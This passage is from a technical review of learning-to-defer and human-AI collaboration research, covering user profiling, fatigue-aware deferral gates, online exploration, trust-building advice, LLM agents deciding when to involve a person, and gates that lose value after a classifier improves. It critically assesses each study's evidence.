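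A new user first labels a small set of images with known classes, 200 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 80 for the tissue patches. The system matches the user to a profile and uses that profile's fusion model on every case. It accepts the user only if its classifier was more accurate than the user on that small set.

| Images | Users accepted | Users' own accuracy | Accuracy after fusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
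| CIFAR-10N photographs | 80 of 80 | 83.6% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 2,022 of 2,571 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Clothing | 182 of 183 | 66.2% | 87.8% |
| Colon tissue | 2 of 3 | 85.8% | 98.8% |

Beating the user is a low standard, especially when the system accepts only users who are less accurate than its classifier. On CIFAR-10H, fusion also beat the classifier alone, whose accuracy works out to 97.1% from the published breakdown of right and wrong answers. But these tests overstate the benefit of fusion, because the researchers simulated the users' test labels from their confusion matrices, so the mistakes depend only on the true class. The tissue test involves no new people, because the same three pathologists supplied the training labels.

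It is also unclear how much the profiles add. Pitawela and colleagues report that a version without profiles lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10H from 94.0% to 91.1%. They also report that this version changed only 0.6% of users' correct labels to wrong ones, which could lower accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so the two results can't both be right.

The entry rule exists because fusion can lower an expert's accuracy, as it did for one pathologist, whose accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.3%. But the rule may exclude people whom fusion would help, since even a classifier weaker than the person can correct some of their errors. A hospital could instead measure each person's fused accuracy on the small labelled set and accept everyone whose accuracy improves.

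### People who tire

L2CU assigns each user a profile only once, so it can't follow someone whose accuracy changes during a shift. Such changes can be large. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

A gate can cause some of this fatigue through the work it assigns. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate with two inputs, the image and the number of cases the person has already handled in the session. The paper's simulated experts warm up and then tire. In one setting, their accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and later falls towards 70%.

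Every deferral now affects later cases. Suppose a person is right 95% of the time when fresh and 70% when tired, and the AI is right on 90% of easy cases. Sending an easy case to the fresh person gains 0.05 correct answers on average. If that leaves the person tired for a later hard case, the average loss on that case is 0.25. The gate learns to account for these effects through reinforcement learning, working through many simulated sessions and receiving a reward for each correct answer.

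Training also adds a penalty whenever the person's share of the work falls outside a chosen range. A range of 55 to 65%, for example, gives coverage of about 40%. Unlike CL2DC's coverage target, which is only a minimum, the range also limits how many cases the AI takes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, mouse bone images and the tissue patches. At equal coverage, it was more accurate than earlier deferral methods, including with fatigue patterns that were not in its training data. But the experts were designed to follow the fatigue formula. Their mistakes were random, every case tired them equally, and they never recovered during a session.

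Mou and colleagues assume no particular pattern and let the gate adjust to the person's results. A recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, receives the image and whether the person's last checked answer was right. In use, whether the person was right can be known only for cases the system deferred, and only once someone has established the correct answer.

They tested this on sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators.

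| Annotator | Ordinary gate | Gate with history | The same gate without feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

The feedback hardly helped the gate, because each expert tired in the same way in training and in testing, so knowing how far the session had gone was nearly enough. A simpler gate with a separate "defer" output for each position in the sequence did just as well. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy fell unexpectedly. For annotator 454, it added 0.58 points during a 15-point drop.

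When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains over the ordinary gate were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. This is better evidence than most tests on simulated experts provide, but such drift in accuracy may be uncommon in simple tasks. Among the 2,571 people who labeled images for CIFAR-10H, Mou and colleagues identify nine who passed the attention checks but became more than ten points less accurate in the second half of their session.

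On chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist tired over each working day and recovered less towards the end of the week. The gate with history raised the average AUC from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers exaggerated the drift to make differences between the methods visible, so the gain would probably be smaller with a real radiologist.

Zhang and colleagues' gate counts the cases it sends to people but doesn't check whether their answers are right. Mou and colleagues' gate checks the answers, but their simulated expert tires at the same rate however many cases the gate sends. A hospital would want a gate that uses both the number of cases and the accuracy of the answers, since a person may tire from the work the gate assigns or from a bad night's sleep.

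### Learning while in use

A gate that stops deferring to a tired person also stops receiving that person's answers, so it can't detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback. The online method by Montreuil and colleagues, which also handles experts who come and go, does this by picking one of the available options at random in a share γ of cases (the exploration rate). Otherwise, it takes the option it estimates to be best. With four tissue types and one pathologist, there are five options, so γ = 0.05 would send an extra 1% of patches to the pathologist.

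Regret here is the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed linear rule chosen with hindsight. Under several assumptions, expected regret is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, where *T* is now the number of cases. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cases therefore multiplies the bound on regret by 100 and divides the bound per case by 10.

A hospital could not use the method unchanged, because the same random choice would give a random diagnosis to the other 4% of patches in the example. Exploring only by sending extra cases to people would be much safer, but the published guarantee is for the full method. One fixed rule is also a weak benchmark if people change a lot, unless the rule's inputs include something that tracks the change, such as the time of day.

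### Agreeing with people to win their trust

When people make decisions with AI advice, their willingness to follow it can change as well as their accuracy. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. An AI that contradicts people when they are confident is therefore less likely to be followed when they are unsure and need its help.

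Suppose a person is right on half of the cases where they feel unsure. These invented figures compare three kinds of advice.

| Advice | Agrees with the confident person | Right when the person is unsure | Team right when the person is unsure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aligned AI | 95% | 60% | 59.5% |
| Complementary AI | 60% | 90% | 74% |
| Switching between them | 95% | 90% | 88% |

The complementary AI is right 90% of the time, but the person follows it only 60% of the time, so the team scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

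The proposed system trains an aligned model to imitate people where they are confident and a complementary model to be right where people are unsure. Because the system can't observe a person's confidence, it compares the aligned model's estimated chance of matching the person with the complementary model's estimated chance of being right, then shows the advice of the model with the higher estimate.

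Amin, Yin and Khanna also argue that a single model can't do both jobs well. They prove that, under certain conditions, as a model approaches the best possible agreement with people, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy elsewhere by a larger amount. In their simulation of college admissions, test scores predict success better for one group of applicants and school grades predict it better for the other, so a single linear rule has to compromise between the groups. But the proof assumes a simple kind of model. Because the two goals apply to different cases, a flexible network that could distinguish those cases could in principle meet both goals, as the pair of models does.

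They tested the system on 4,054 photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. People were right on 65.1% of these.

| Advice from | AI alone | Team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching system | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching system produced the best team result, but the system alone was 7.5 points more accurate than the team. The team therefore did not achieve complementarity, and AI-only mode would have been the better choice. The researchers had also stopped training each model at about human accuracy to leave people something to contribute. Two such models can contain more information than one, so part of the system's lead over the ordinary model may come from using two models rather than from trust. The researchers simulated the team's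 decisions with the same rule about trust that motivated the design.

If people do behave this way, agreement has another disadvantage. An AI that imitates a confident person will also repeat that person's confident mistakes, so its agreement is no longer evidence that the person is right. Showing no advice when the person is confident would avoid this, but it may not build trust as well as agreement does.

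### When the model chooses who leads

Language models that work as agents can act as their own gate, deciding at each step whether to continue alone or involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small mazes. A model and a person each controlled a figure in the maze. Only one figure could move per turn, and the team won when either reached the exit. The model decided whether to move its own figure, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or hand over the move without a suggestion.

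The researchers placed the model's figure two steps closer to the exit than the person's, equally close, or two steps farther away. They also measured how well each model solved mazes alone. The last three columns show how often the model gave the person the first move.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal | Person closer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
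| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models involved the person mostly when the person had the advantage. Command R, a 2024 model, involved the person more often overall, but less often when the person was closer than when the person and the model were equally close. Ranking models by how often they involve the person would therefore make the worst gate look the most cooperative. The strong models still suggested the direction when they involved the person, and no model handed over a first move without a suggestion.

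The study covers only four models, and four of its authors played all 480 games, so Li and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. The maze also makes gating unusually easy, because a model that can find the shortest path can calculate exactly who has the advantage. Even so, the best models kept the first move in about one in six of the games where the person was closer. A gate for tissue patches has to estimate a pathologist's advantage from past cases, which it can't do just by being able to classify tissue.

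### When the model overtakes the people

A gate trained when people were stronger can start to lower accuracy after the model improves. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of all cases. The gate sends 30% of the cases to a person, who is right on 80% of them, while the classifier would be right on 60%. The accuracy identity from the beginning gives an overall accuracy of 0.80 + 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.86.

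The hospital then installs a new classifier that is right on 92% of all cases and on 88% of those the gate sends to the person. If the gate stays the same, the system scores 0.92 + 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.88) = 0.896. Staff see accuracy rise from 86% to 89.6% and may conclude that the gate still works, although the classifier alone would now score 92%. If the gate must give people a minimum share of cases, like the lower limit in Zhang and colleagues' range, it would keep sending them cases even after retraining.

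The person may still be useful, but on fewer cases. If the person is right 90% of the time on a group that makes up 5% of cases, and the new classifier is right 60% of the time on the same group, a gate that sends only that group to the person would raise overall accuracy from 0.92 to 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.935.

How badly a gate fails when the model or the person changes depends on its inputs. LECODU's and CL2DC's gates receive only the image, so they would keep routing each image the same way. A gate with a confidence threshold adjusts partly, because a better model is usually confident on more cases, but the old threshold may not suit the new model's scores. Designs that estimate the person's accuracy separately from the classifier's are the easiest to update, since the hospital can replace one estimate and keep the other. It can't do this for assisted decisions, because the person's accuracy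 then depends on what the AI shows them.

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the result of each possible action, such as leaving the case to the AI, asking a person without showing the AI's answer, or asking with a particular display. The gate adds the current price of a human answer to the predicted loss of each action that involves a person, then compares the totals.

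Suppose the predicted losses for those three actions are 0.20, 0.13 and 0.10. If a human answer adds 0.05, the gate chooses the display, for a total of 0.15. On a night when few doctors are available and an answer adds 0.12, the display's total rises to 0.22, so the gate leaves the case to the AI at 0.20. The gate doesn't need retraining because only the loss added by a human answer has changed.

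In three tests, on yes-or-no classification, radiologists working with an AI, and house prices, Gao and colleagues' method did about as well as the alternatives or better. It needs past records in which people saw the different displays. Its predictions hold only while people respond as they did in those records, so a new classifier or more experienced staff would make them out of date.

Updating any of these systems requires new human answers on cases with a known outcome, and a gate that sends almost every case to the AI collects very few. A hospital can send a random sample of cases to both the person and the classifier, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the person is right on 80% of cases, the classifier is right on 88%, and exactly one of them is right on a quarter of cases, a sample of 100 measures the 8-point difference with a standard error of about 5 points. A sample of 400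 reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points, which is usually enough to show that the classifier has overtaken the person.
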